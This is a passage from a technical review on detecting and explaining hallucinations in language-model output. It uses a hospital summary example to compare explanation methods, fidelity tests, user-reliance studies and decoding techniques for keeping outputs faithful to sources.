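Ratings for detail fell the most, while ratings for accuracy fell less. The suggested reason is that a slight error gives the language model few conflicting facts to work from. With so few examples, the exact averages are not very reliable, but the trend is a concern because readers most need help with small errors. The sample contained only faulty summaries, so the ratings don't cover explanations of false alarms.

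One explanation of an error in a summary about the cricketer Ben Stokes makes three points. The first, which is correct, is that the summary has him breaking his neck, whereas the article says he broke his wrist punching a locker. The second is that the summary places him at the Kensington Oval when he is preparing for a match in Barbados, but that ground is in Barbados. The third is that the relationship between the ground and England is "more nuanced". A doctor could check the first point in seconds but would waste time on the others.

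### Verdicts and reasons from one small model

In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to both detect hallucinations and explain them. Most of their training sets had labels but no explanations, so they had a larger Llama model write a verdict and an explanation for each example. They kept only the 93.7 per cent of explanations whose verdict matched the existing label, and people checked a sample.

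HuDEx was more accurate than GPT-4o on all four test sets that matched its training data. The margins ranged from 3 points on HaluEval's questions (89.6 against 86.6 per cent) to 9 points on FactCHD, a set of factual claims without source passages. The HaluEval result is weak evidence that HuDEx can detect hallucinations, because flagging the longer answers works even better on those questions. On ordinary user requests, which HuDEx had not seen in training, GPT-4o was more accurate (78.0 against 72.6 per cent).

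The explanations were less impressive. GPT-4o rated them for factuality and clarity, each out of 3. For factuality, HuDEx scored 2.30 on HaluEval's questions and 2.22 on FaithDial, a dialogue dataset, while the larger Llama model scored 2.42 and 2.59. HuDEx scored higher for clarity, at 2.52 and 2.42. The two scales may not be directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that an explanation can be clearer than it is accurate.

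Lee and colleagues trained detection and explanation as separate tasks with separate prompts. A correct explanation therefore shows the doctor why the text is wrong, but not necessarily how the model detected the error.

### A small classifier and a large explainer

Most text in ordinary use contains no hallucination, so having a large model explain every sentence would waste time and money. *SLM Meets LLM* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft design in which a small classifier checks every sentence and a large model explains only the ones it flags. At the rates in the hospital example, the large model would handle 135 claims instead of 1,000.

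The explanation can fail when the large model's output contradicts the classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags the claim about 412 adults, and the program prompts the large model to explain why the claim is a hallucination. The model may generate a false reason, or it may answer that the source does give 412. In the second case, the doctor would receive a warning and an explanation that contradicts it.

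Hu and colleagues tried three prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the explainer. The simplest asked only for an explanation. Another let the model answer "UNKNOWN" if it could not explain the flag. The third listed categories of hallucination, drawn from real examples, plus one for text that wasn't a hallucination. Human annotators then judged whether each explanation supported the flag.

The "UNKNOWN" option caught only 8 to 42 per cent of the disagreements, depending on the dataset. In the rest, the model wrote that the text was fine without using the option. With the categories, the program caught at least 99.7 per cent of them. After it removed those cases, only about 0.1 to 1 per cent of the remaining explanations contradicted the flag. Asking the explainer to choose from specific categories therefore seems much safer than letting it opt out.

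When the program finds a disagreement, Hu and colleagues propose holding back the disputed text or using the case to improve the classifier. In their tests, the explainer with the categories disputed 61 to 82 per cent of the false flags. When it disputed a flag, it was right 99 per cent of the time on the fact-checking dataset FEVER but only 76 per cent on HaluEval's summaries.

Dropping every disputed flag would have lost some real warnings, since nearly a quarter of the disputed summaries did contain hallucinations. For medical text, it would be better to show the doctor the claim and the source, with a note that the two models disagree. A service with less at stake might accept losing those warnings.

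These rates may not hold for a real classifier. Hu and colleagues simulated one by mixing hallucinated and correct texts and treating all of them as flagged. A real classifier's false alarms would probably be harder cases, such as loose paraphrases, and the explainer might misjudge those too. The explainer also has no access to the classifier's computation, so even when it agrees with a flag, its reason for rejecting the text may not be the classifier's.

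### FaithLens

FaithLens, a single 8-billion-parameter model, produces both the verdict and the explanation. It slightly outperformed GPT-5.2 in the comparison of checkers. Si and colleagues trained it first on synthetic explanations and then with reinforcement learning.

For each of 35,554 labelled document-claim pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, wrote out its reasoning, an explanation for a reader and a verdict. Three filters then removed about two-thirds of the examples.

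| Filter | An example stays if | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Label | DeepSeek's verdict matches the existing label | 14,258 |
| Explanation | Adding the explanation makes the correct label more probable for the untrained Llama model | 4,363 |
| Diversity | It helps the untrained model with at least half of a varied set of test examples | 5,004 |

The label filter alone removed 40 per cent, a high rate of disagreement for a model that scored 84.4 on the benchmark. This suggests that many of the training pairs were unusually hard or had doubtful labels.

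The explanation filter uses perplexity, which for a one-token label is 1 divided by the label's probability. Suppose that after reading the trial account, the 28 per cent claim and DeepSeek's reasoning, the Llama model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.80, which is a perplexity of 1.25. If adding the explanation raises the probability to 0.90, the perplexity falls to 1.11 and the filter keeps the example. If a muddled explanation lowers the probability to 0.75, the perplexity rises to 1.33 and the filter discards the example. The input includes the reasoning both with and without the explanation, so the filter measures only what the explanation adds.

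For the diversity filter, the program sorted the examples into ten groups by meaning and used the most central example in each group as a test. It then put each candidate into the prompt as a demonstration and kept the candidate if it made the correct label more probable in at least five of the ten tests. Without this filter, the training data could have consisted mostly of easy examples of one kind.

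The remaining 11,929 examples taught FaithLens to write its reasoning, then an explanation, then a verdict. In the reinforcement learning that followed, on 16,714 other examples, each output could earn up to 3 points:

$$R = R_{\text{pred}} + R_{\text{exp}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

It earned one point for the correct verdict and one for using the required format. It earned a third if a weaker model, the untrained Llama, reached the correct verdict when given the document, the claim and the explanation. The explanation "The source gives 18 per cent, not 28" would probably earn this point, but one that discussed only the number of participants might not.

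Si and colleagues tested each part by leaving it out. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and the table gives the average as a percentage.

| Version | Macro-F1 of verdicts | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
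| None of the three filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| No initial training on explanations | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| No explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Strong model in place of the weaker one | 85.9 | 86.5 |

The explanation filter and explanation reward mainly improved the explanations, while the label filter mattered most for the verdicts. Replacing the weaker model with DeepSeek lowered the explanation score by 3.9 points. Si and colleagues suggest that a strong model can ignore a bad explanation and still reach the right verdict, so bad explanations also get the reward.

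The reward measures how useful an explanation is to the weaker model, not its fidelity. The weaker model has no access to how FaithLens reached its verdict, and it could reach the correct label because the explanation states the conclusion, even if the reason given is wrong. Because the program adds the points together, an explanation that leads the weaker model to the correct label earns its point even when FaithLens's verdict is wrong. FaithLens writes its explanation before its verdict, so the explanation may well influence the verdict, but the reward doesn't test whether it does.

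The explanation the doctor reads is also tidier than the reasoning that precedes it. That reasoning scored only 75.5 when judged as an explanation, but leaving it out of the initial training lowered the F1 before reinforcement learning from 82.6 to 75.8.

For a human comparison, three university students judged explanations by FaithLens and GPT-4o for 120 examples, ten from each dataset, and the majority decided.

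| Quality | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

FaithLens's explanations gave more information, and GPT-4o's were slightly easier to read. GPT-4o is a weak baseline by current standards. GPT-4.1 rated GPT-4o's explanations at 84.1 and GPT-5.2's at 94.4, but the students didn't compare FaithLens with GPT-5.2. Their judgments also measure plausibility rather than utility.

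GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts, so its scores don't cover persuasive defences of wrong flags.

FaithLens can be good at explaining that a claim mentions something the document doesn't. In one example, the claim mentions the Lanham Act, a US trademark law. OpenAI's o1 replied only that the document does not mention the act. FaithLens listed the laws that the document does name, including the Truth in Lending Act, and pointed out that the Lanham Act was not among them. An explanation of the prize could likewise say that the source covers enrolment, relapses and withdrawals, but nothing about the author.

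### Explaining why a checker is unsure

Suppose the hospital also has a press release that gives the reduction as 28 per cent. The press release supports the summary but the trial account contradicts it, so a checker may be unsure, and a score alone would not show why. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, which identifies the agreements and conflicts behind a checker's uncertainty.

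CLUE measures uncertainty as the entropy of the checker's probabilities for three verdicts (supported, refuted and neutral). Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10, which occurs when all three are equal. Computing the entropy takes a single run of the checker.

It then looks for pairs of phrases that link the claim to each passage, and the passages to each other. It takes the last-layer attention head that matters most to the verdict and averages that head's attention between each pair of tokens in both directions. A clustering program groups strongly linked tokens into phrases, such as "28 per cent" in the claim and "18 per cent" in the trial account. Another language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

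The checker receives the three most important pairs and writes its verdict and an explanation. For example, it might write that the claim is probably "supported" because the press release also gives 28 per cent, but that this is uncertain because the trial account gives 18 per cent. The doctor then knows to find out which source to trust.

A second version also steers the checker's attention towards the chosen phrases while it writes. In 100 selected heads, it multiplies the attention on all other tokens by 0.01 and rescales the total to 1. Phrases that had 20 per cent of a head's attention would then have $0.2/(0.2+0.008)$, or about 96 per cent.

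Sun and colleagues tested both versions on health claims and on more general fact-checking, with models of 9 to 14 billion parameters. Human raters found CLUE's explanations more helpful and informative than those from an ordinary prompt that asked for the conflicting phrases. CLUE also did better on a fidelity test based on small changes to the input, but its explanations correlated only weakly with the checker's uncertainty, at about 0.10 at best. For the ordinary prompt, every correlation was negative.

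The explanations also left out much of what the checker had received. Even in the best case, they mentioned only 44 per cent of the selected pairs, and a fifth of the pairs they mentioned had not been selected. Showing the selected phrases next to the explanation would let a reader see what was missing.

CLUE's written reasons come closer than the others to explaining the detector, because they start from the checker's own probabilities and attention. However, strong attention to a phrase doesn't prove that the phrase caused the uncertainty. Like a probe, CLUE needs access to the model's internal values.

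### Choosing a form

None of these studies compares all the forms of explanation on the same errors and with the same readers, so the choice among them has to depend mainly on what each form can show.

| Task and evidence | Suggested form | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summary or answer with a short source | Highlight beside the source sentence | The source may have no sentence on the subject |
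| Summary of a long document | The highest-scoring cells of an entailment map, with their sentences | A claim may depend on several passages together |
| Names, dates or orders that a database records | The contrasting fact from the database | A missing record can look like an error |
| Dialogue | Highlight beside the earlier message or customer record | The claim may make no sense without its context |
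| Claim that the source doesn't mention | Written reason listing what the source covers | The search may have missed a passage |
| Sources that disagree | The conflicting passages with a short written reason | The reason may leave out an important conflict |
| Question with no source | Counts of the model's different answers | The model may repeat the same error every time |

The right form of explanation depends on the reader as much as on the task. A doctor in a hurry needs the flagged figure and the sentence that contradicts it, and a paragraph of reasoning would only slow the check. An editor of a long report may want a map of the whole document showing where the errors cluster. Someone who doesn't know the subject may need a written reason that explains the terms. In each case, the explanation should quote the evidence so that the reader can reject a mistaken flag.

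An explanation can also combine different forms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the work on CLUE, describes highlights as a natural link between the input and the model's answer. A written reason that refers to highlighted phrases is easier to check than one that does not.

A developer trying to repair the detector needs different information. For the mistaken flag on the mention of 412 adults, the developer needs the classifier's score, the passage it received and the explainer's output contradicting the flag, even if no doctor would want to read them.

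## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and helps its reader

A hospital may want to attach notes such as "the source gives 18 per cent, not 28" to its flags. It needs to test the notes separately for fidelity, plausibility and utility, because the wording of a note doesn't show what the detector computed or how a busy doctor will respond.

### Deleting the evidence an explanation cites

Suppose two detectors each give the claim "cut relapses by 28 per cent" a score of 0.95, with an explanation that cites the words "18 per cent" in the source. If the explanation has fidelity, deleting those words should lower the score a lot, and deleting other words should hardly change it. The table shows invented results.

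| Source text the detector receives | Detector that compares figures | Detector that flags every percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All except "18 per cent" | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| All except three random words (average of 20 tries) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Only "18 per cent" | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Only three random words (average of 20 tries) | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Two measures summarise this. If $f$ is the detector's score, $x$ the whole source and $r$ the cited words, then

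$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the detector's score drops when the cited words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning the score barely changes when only those words are kept. For the first detector, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.15, compared with 0.02 and 0.65 for random words. For the second detector, both are 0. Random words also get this perfect sufficiency score, so the cited words played no special part in the verdict.

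Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, describe two weaknesses of tests that remove words from a text and measure how the score changes. A text with words missing is unlike the text a model saw in training, so the score may change just because the input is odd. The tests also have no correct explanation to compare the model's explanation against.

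If the trial account gave the 18 per cent figure twice, deleting one mention might change nothing, even though the detector had used it. The invented prize leaves nothing to delete, so a tester could instead add "The lead author won a national prize" to the source and see whether the flag disappears. Changing "18" to "28" in the source should likewise clear the flag on the percentage, and it leaves a natural sentence. A written reason can be tested this way only if it identifies particular words or facts.

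### Checking highlights against a known answer

Sun and colleagues built cases in which they knew what information the model had used to answer. In one, the question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. From memory, the model answers Newport, but a passage in its input places the club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so an accurate highlight should mark it. Other cases add a second false passage that places the club in Calgary, and the highlight must show which passage the model used.

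The team compared four kinds of highlight on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Feature ablation blanks out one token at a time and measures the effect on the answer's score. Integrated gradients gradually changes the input from blank to the real text and estimates each token's effect from how steeply the score changes along the way. A third method displays the attention weights of the most influential head in the last layer. The fourth, the team's own MechLight, searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over its rival and displays that head's attention.

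Integrated gradients and last-layer attention do well on the usual fidelity tests, but here they barely distinguished answers taken from the passage from answers taken from memory. With one conflicting passage, their five top-ranked tokens removed only about 9 per cent of the uncertainty about where the answer came from. Feature ablation typically removed about 20 per cent and MechLight about 17 per cent. All four methods became less accurate as the passages got longer. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the two attention-based methods, last-layer attention and MechLight, tended to favour the earlier one.

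Deletion tests still have some value despite these results. Sun and colleagues note that feature ablation, which is often among the best methods on fidelity tests, also did fairly well here. MechLight may have had an advantage because it chooses its attention head according to which source the answer came from. Last-layer attention did poorly, which is a reason for caution about CLUE, since CLUE uses similar attention weights to pick the phrases in its explanations.

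Fidelity metrics can also disagree with each other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines the reasoning that models write before an answer. Some of its metrics alter the text, for example by cutting the reasoning short, and others alter the model's parameters. Training a model to do better on a text-based metric also improved the parameter-based one in 40 of 48 cases. Training on a parameter-based metric improved the text-based one in 47 of 55, though the size of the gains varied widely. Improving one metric therefore usually improves the other, but not always. The study didn't cover explanations of detectors, where the agreement could be better or worse.

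### What ratings measure

A language model that rates explanations, like the one in the FaithLens tests, can check whether the source gives 18 per cent, but it normally has no access to the detector's computation. If both detectors in the table give it the same note, it has no basis for rating the notes differently, although only one note describes what its detector did. Its rating therefore measures plausibility and, at best, whether the note is right about the text. People who see only the text have the same limitation.

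Even so, readers often assume that explanations are faithful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations were at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people whether an explanation had helped them understand how a model reached its answer. People said yes 56.5 per cent of the time for the model's own written reasoning, and 83 per cent of the time for an argument that a different model wrote afterwards from only the question and the answer, without access to the first model's reasoning.

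Ratings also depend on which explanations are rated. The FaithLens tests rated only the explanations of correct verdicts. In the hospital example, this would cover the 40 correct flags and leave out the 95 false ones. Suppose that doctors accept 90 per cent of all flags when each comes with a persuasive written reason. They correct 36 errors but also wrongly change about 86 correct claims. If each flag came with a note quoting the source instead, they might still accept 90 per cent of the correct flags but only 20 per cent of the false ones, and so wrongly change 19 correct claims. A rating based only on the correct flags could give both kinds of note the same score. The hospital should therefore rate explanations of false flags separately and count convincing ones against the system.

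### Explanations and sources beside an answer

Testing whether an explanation helps its reader means measuring what people do. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it, which studies often mix together. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine suspicion. They also warn against using satisfaction or confidence as a substitute for these measures. In one experiment they review, people found a search tool built on a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

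In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time, which participants didn't know. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Every participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers counted an answer as accepted if the participant's final answer matched Theta's.

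| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column averages the participants' accuracy on right and wrong answers. Without help, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

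The explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 4.6, although the main analysis doesn't test the 4.6-point rise separately. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the result wouldn't hold for invented or irrelevant links.

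The best choice depends on how often the system is right. If Theta were right nine times out of ten and people accepted its answers at the same rates, accuracy would be 74 per cent with both shown and 69 per cent with sources alone. Showing sources alone is best when errors are common or when accepting one would have especially serious consequences.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. Clicking was voluntary, so part of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

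Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta, for example, answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest pointing out such contradictions to readers, but this would not help when a wrong explanation is consistent.

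### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied a task closer to checking a flag. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or do more research. Participants had five minutes per claim and could open two evidence documents in the same window.

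One group saw explanations of the verdict. A second saw CLUE's explanations of the model's uncertainty, lightly edited by the researchers. A third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |
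| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but how often they used the verdicts did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.164). Helpfulness ratings alone would have suggested a benefit that didn't show up in people's decisions. With about 70 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

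The certainty figure influenced people. They used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 46.5 per cent of those with low certainty. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common for right verdicts than for wrong ones, so people were relying on a figure unrelated to accuracy.

All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one evidence document, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues attribute this partly to having the documents in the same window, since few people in other studies follow external links. But explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with them.

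Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself improved decisions. It also can't show whether people who declined a wrong verdict had found the mistake, because their only other option was to do more research.

### Arguments for and against

A person who can't check the evidence depends much more on the explanation. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Four were wrong, and each mistaken judgment reduced the person's bonus by 25 cents. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw one of the following: R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the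 answer.

The paper gives each group's accuracy $A$ and recall $R$, which here is the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is

$$m = 1 + R - 2A$$

For the group that saw only the answer, this is $1 + 0.609 - 2 \times 0.538$, or about 53 per cent. Another table in the paper reports the same share directly, and the two figures differ by about one percentage point in most groups.

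| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (computed) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 54.0% |

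The paper's abstract states that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations increase acceptance "regardless of their correctness". The results for one-sided arguments fit this claim, although these arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 or 5 points. The results for the full reasoning don't fit it, because acceptance rose by about 15 points for right answers and barely changed for wrong ones.

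People who saw the full reasoning were as accurate as those who saw two-sided arguments, and people who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw no explanation. These results conflict with the abstract, which also describes two-sided arguments as the only format that genuinely helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The statistical tests give limited support to the two-sided format. People accepted significantly fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided arguments (p = 0.017), but not significantly fewer than with no explanation (p = 0.156). Their accuracy was significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.032) in a model that allowed for differences between people and between problems. The unadjusted difference in accuracy was 7.3 points, but its 95 per cent interval (−2.6 to 17.0) includes zero, as does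 the interval for the effect size in the comparison with one-sided arguments. The paper doesn't test one-sided arguments against no explanation, so the increase from 53 to 58 per cent could be chance.

Palod and colleagues also ran 15 tests in all, and neither of the two significant results above would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 tests. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. A study would need roughly 320 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points, and more if one person's judgments tend to be similar.

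Two-sided arguments might hinder people who know the subject. On problems that participants said they could solve at once, accuracy was 80 per cent with no explanation and 61.5 per cent with arguments on both sides. These problems made up a small share of the judgments, so the gap may be due to chance, but a hospital should check for it before giving such arguments to doctors. The arguments against an answer were also partly hypothetical. For one correct answer, the opposing argument listed possible calculation mistakes but no actual ones.

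### From explaining an answer to explaining a flag

None of the three experiments tested explanations of a hallucination flag. Kim et al. and Palod et al. explained an answer to a question. Warren et al. explained a verdict on a single claim, which is much closer to explaining a flag, but their participants didn't have a longer text to correct.

The risk of persuasion probably carries over to flags, since a doctor who accepts a false flag makes the same kind of mistake as a participant who accepts a wrong answer. Sources may help even more with flags, because the evidence is often one sentence that the program can print next to the claim. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about possible errors have weak and mixed effects, while information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising. A flag on a particular figure is at least specific in that way.

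A two-sided note is also easier to write for a flag than for an exam problem, because both sides can quote the source. For the mistaken flag on the 412 adults, the note would quote "Two participants withdrew" for the flag and "The trial enrolled 412 adults" against it. The doctor could then reject the flag in seconds, though whether doctors would do so is untested.

The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to the hospital. Half of the answers or verdicts were wrong in all three experiments, but 70 per cent of the flags are wrong in the hospital example, and doctors who notice this may start ignoring flags however good the explanations are. The participants were also members of the public doing short paid tasks. Because every item came with an answer or a verdict, the experiments couldn't show whether people read less carefully where a detector has flagged nothing. Less careful reading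 would matter in the hospital because the detector misses 10 of the 50 false claims.

The hospital could run the missing experiment itself. It would take summaries with known errors, including some the detector had missed, and randomly assign doctors to see flags alone, flags with the source sentence, flags with a written reason, or flags with evidence on both sides. It would then count the errors the doctors corrected, the correct claims they changed, the errors they left in unflagged text, and the minutes they spent.

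## Reducing hallucination while the answer is being written

A flag helps the doctor only after the model has written "28 per cent". The system could instead try to keep the wrong figure out of the summary. It can give the model evidence, make the model rely on that evidence, check and revise the draft, and delete any claim that remains doubtful. None of these steps requires retraining the model.

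### What search fixes

Models with web search come close to solving questions that have one short answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search is right 95.1 per cent of the time, and about 3 per cent of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) give these figures in *HALLUHARD* as a reason for building a harder test. HalluHard has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is told to cite a source for its factual claims.

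An automatic judge extracts the cited claims, searches the web and reads the sources in full where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but claimed that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For coding, the judge looks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole response.

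The table gives hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
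| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, and nearly all of the improvement was on research and medical questions. With search, Opus did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

These rates are much higher than a user would meet in ordinary conversation, because the questions are deliberately hard and the judge is strict. It fails claims that their source supports only in part, and even true statements if the citation has a wrong year or page number. The rates come from samples of up to five claims per answer, from 100 conversations in each subject except coding. When two postgraduates labelled about 120 claims on research questions, the judge's labels matched theirs for 97.0 per cent of references and 87.9 per cent of content. Any one figure could therefore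 be off by several points, though that is hardly enough to explain a fall from 84.0 to 29.6. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Search reduces false references more than it reduces misreporting of real sources. On research questions, it cut Opus's false references from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent of claims and its unsupported content from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. Unsupported content includes false references, because a work that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting them leaves the claims that cite a real work but misreport it, which fell from about 45 to 23 per cent of all claims for Opus but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, at about 47 per cent without search and 46 per cent with it.

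Fan and colleagues suggest that one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search links. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopaedic pages, which are easier to read. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from its choice of sources. A hospital building its own system should fetch the full text of a paper and put the relevant passages in the model's input, since a model given only a title and a short extract may guess the rest.

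A model that decides when to search may also skip a search when one is most needed. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented papers and artworks and about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and tended to guess when it was real. The researchers suggest that a model's training data contains traces of an obscure work, enough to prompt an answer but too few to get it right. This fits the finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline.

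### Longer reasoning and longer conversations

Reasoning before answering is another possible remedy. It lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8 to 64.8 per cent for GPT-5 and from 58.8 to 53.8 per cent for GPT-5.2, but made no real difference for DeepSeek's model (75.8 per cent without and 76.8 with). More reasoning did not reliably help further. On legal questions, Opus's rate was about 45 per cent at low, medium and high effort, but its answers grew longer, and the number of claims that could be judged rose from 1,184 to 1,454. This implies that the number of faulty claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651, even though the rate fell slightly.

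Lowering the temperature, a common suggestion, had almost no effect. Opus averaged 60.0 per cent at temperature 0 and 59.6 per cent at temperature 1. A lower temperature doesn't help when the model's most likely token is wrong.

Errors also carry over from one turn to the next. The hallucination rate rose in later turns on legal, research and medical questions, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the model's earlier mistakes remaining in the conversation and influencing what it writes next. On research questions, about 20 per cent of the false references in GPT-5.2's first answers reappeared later (34 of 166), compared with about 4 per cent for Opus (10 of 256). Copying at these rates probably can't explain the whole rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the simulated user was told to be specific. In coding, the hallucination rate fell as the conversation went on,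 perhaps because requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

A chat service can break this chain by checking each answer before adding it to the conversation history. If the first reply gives 28 per cent and a checker finds the correct figure, the service should correct the history as well as telling the doctor. Otherwise the next answer may use the wrong figure, for example to calculate how many patients the treatment would help.

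### Making the model use its source

A model can be given the right passage and still not follow it. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report that models given a relevant passage still often add unsupported information or contradict the passage. One cause is that the model learned a different answer in training.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a way to reduce the influence of memory, called context-aware decoding. At each step, the program runs the model twice, once with the source $c$ and once without it. It then raises the probability of tokens that the source makes more likely and lowers the probability of those that it makes less likely. With $x$ as the question or instruction and $y_{<t}$ as the text so far, the new probability of a token is

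$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment and 0 gives ordinary decoding. The program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model has written "cut relapses by" and has learned the figure 28 per cent from a similar trial in its training data. The source gives 18 per cent, which makes 18 more likely as the next number, but still less likely than 28.

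| Next token | Without the source | With the source | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "18" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| "28" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Including the source makes "18" four times as likely, so with $\alpha = 1$ its weight is 0.40 × 4 = 1.6. The weight for "28" is 0.50 × 0.625 ≈ 0.31. Ordinary decoding would favour 28, while either adjustment favours 18.

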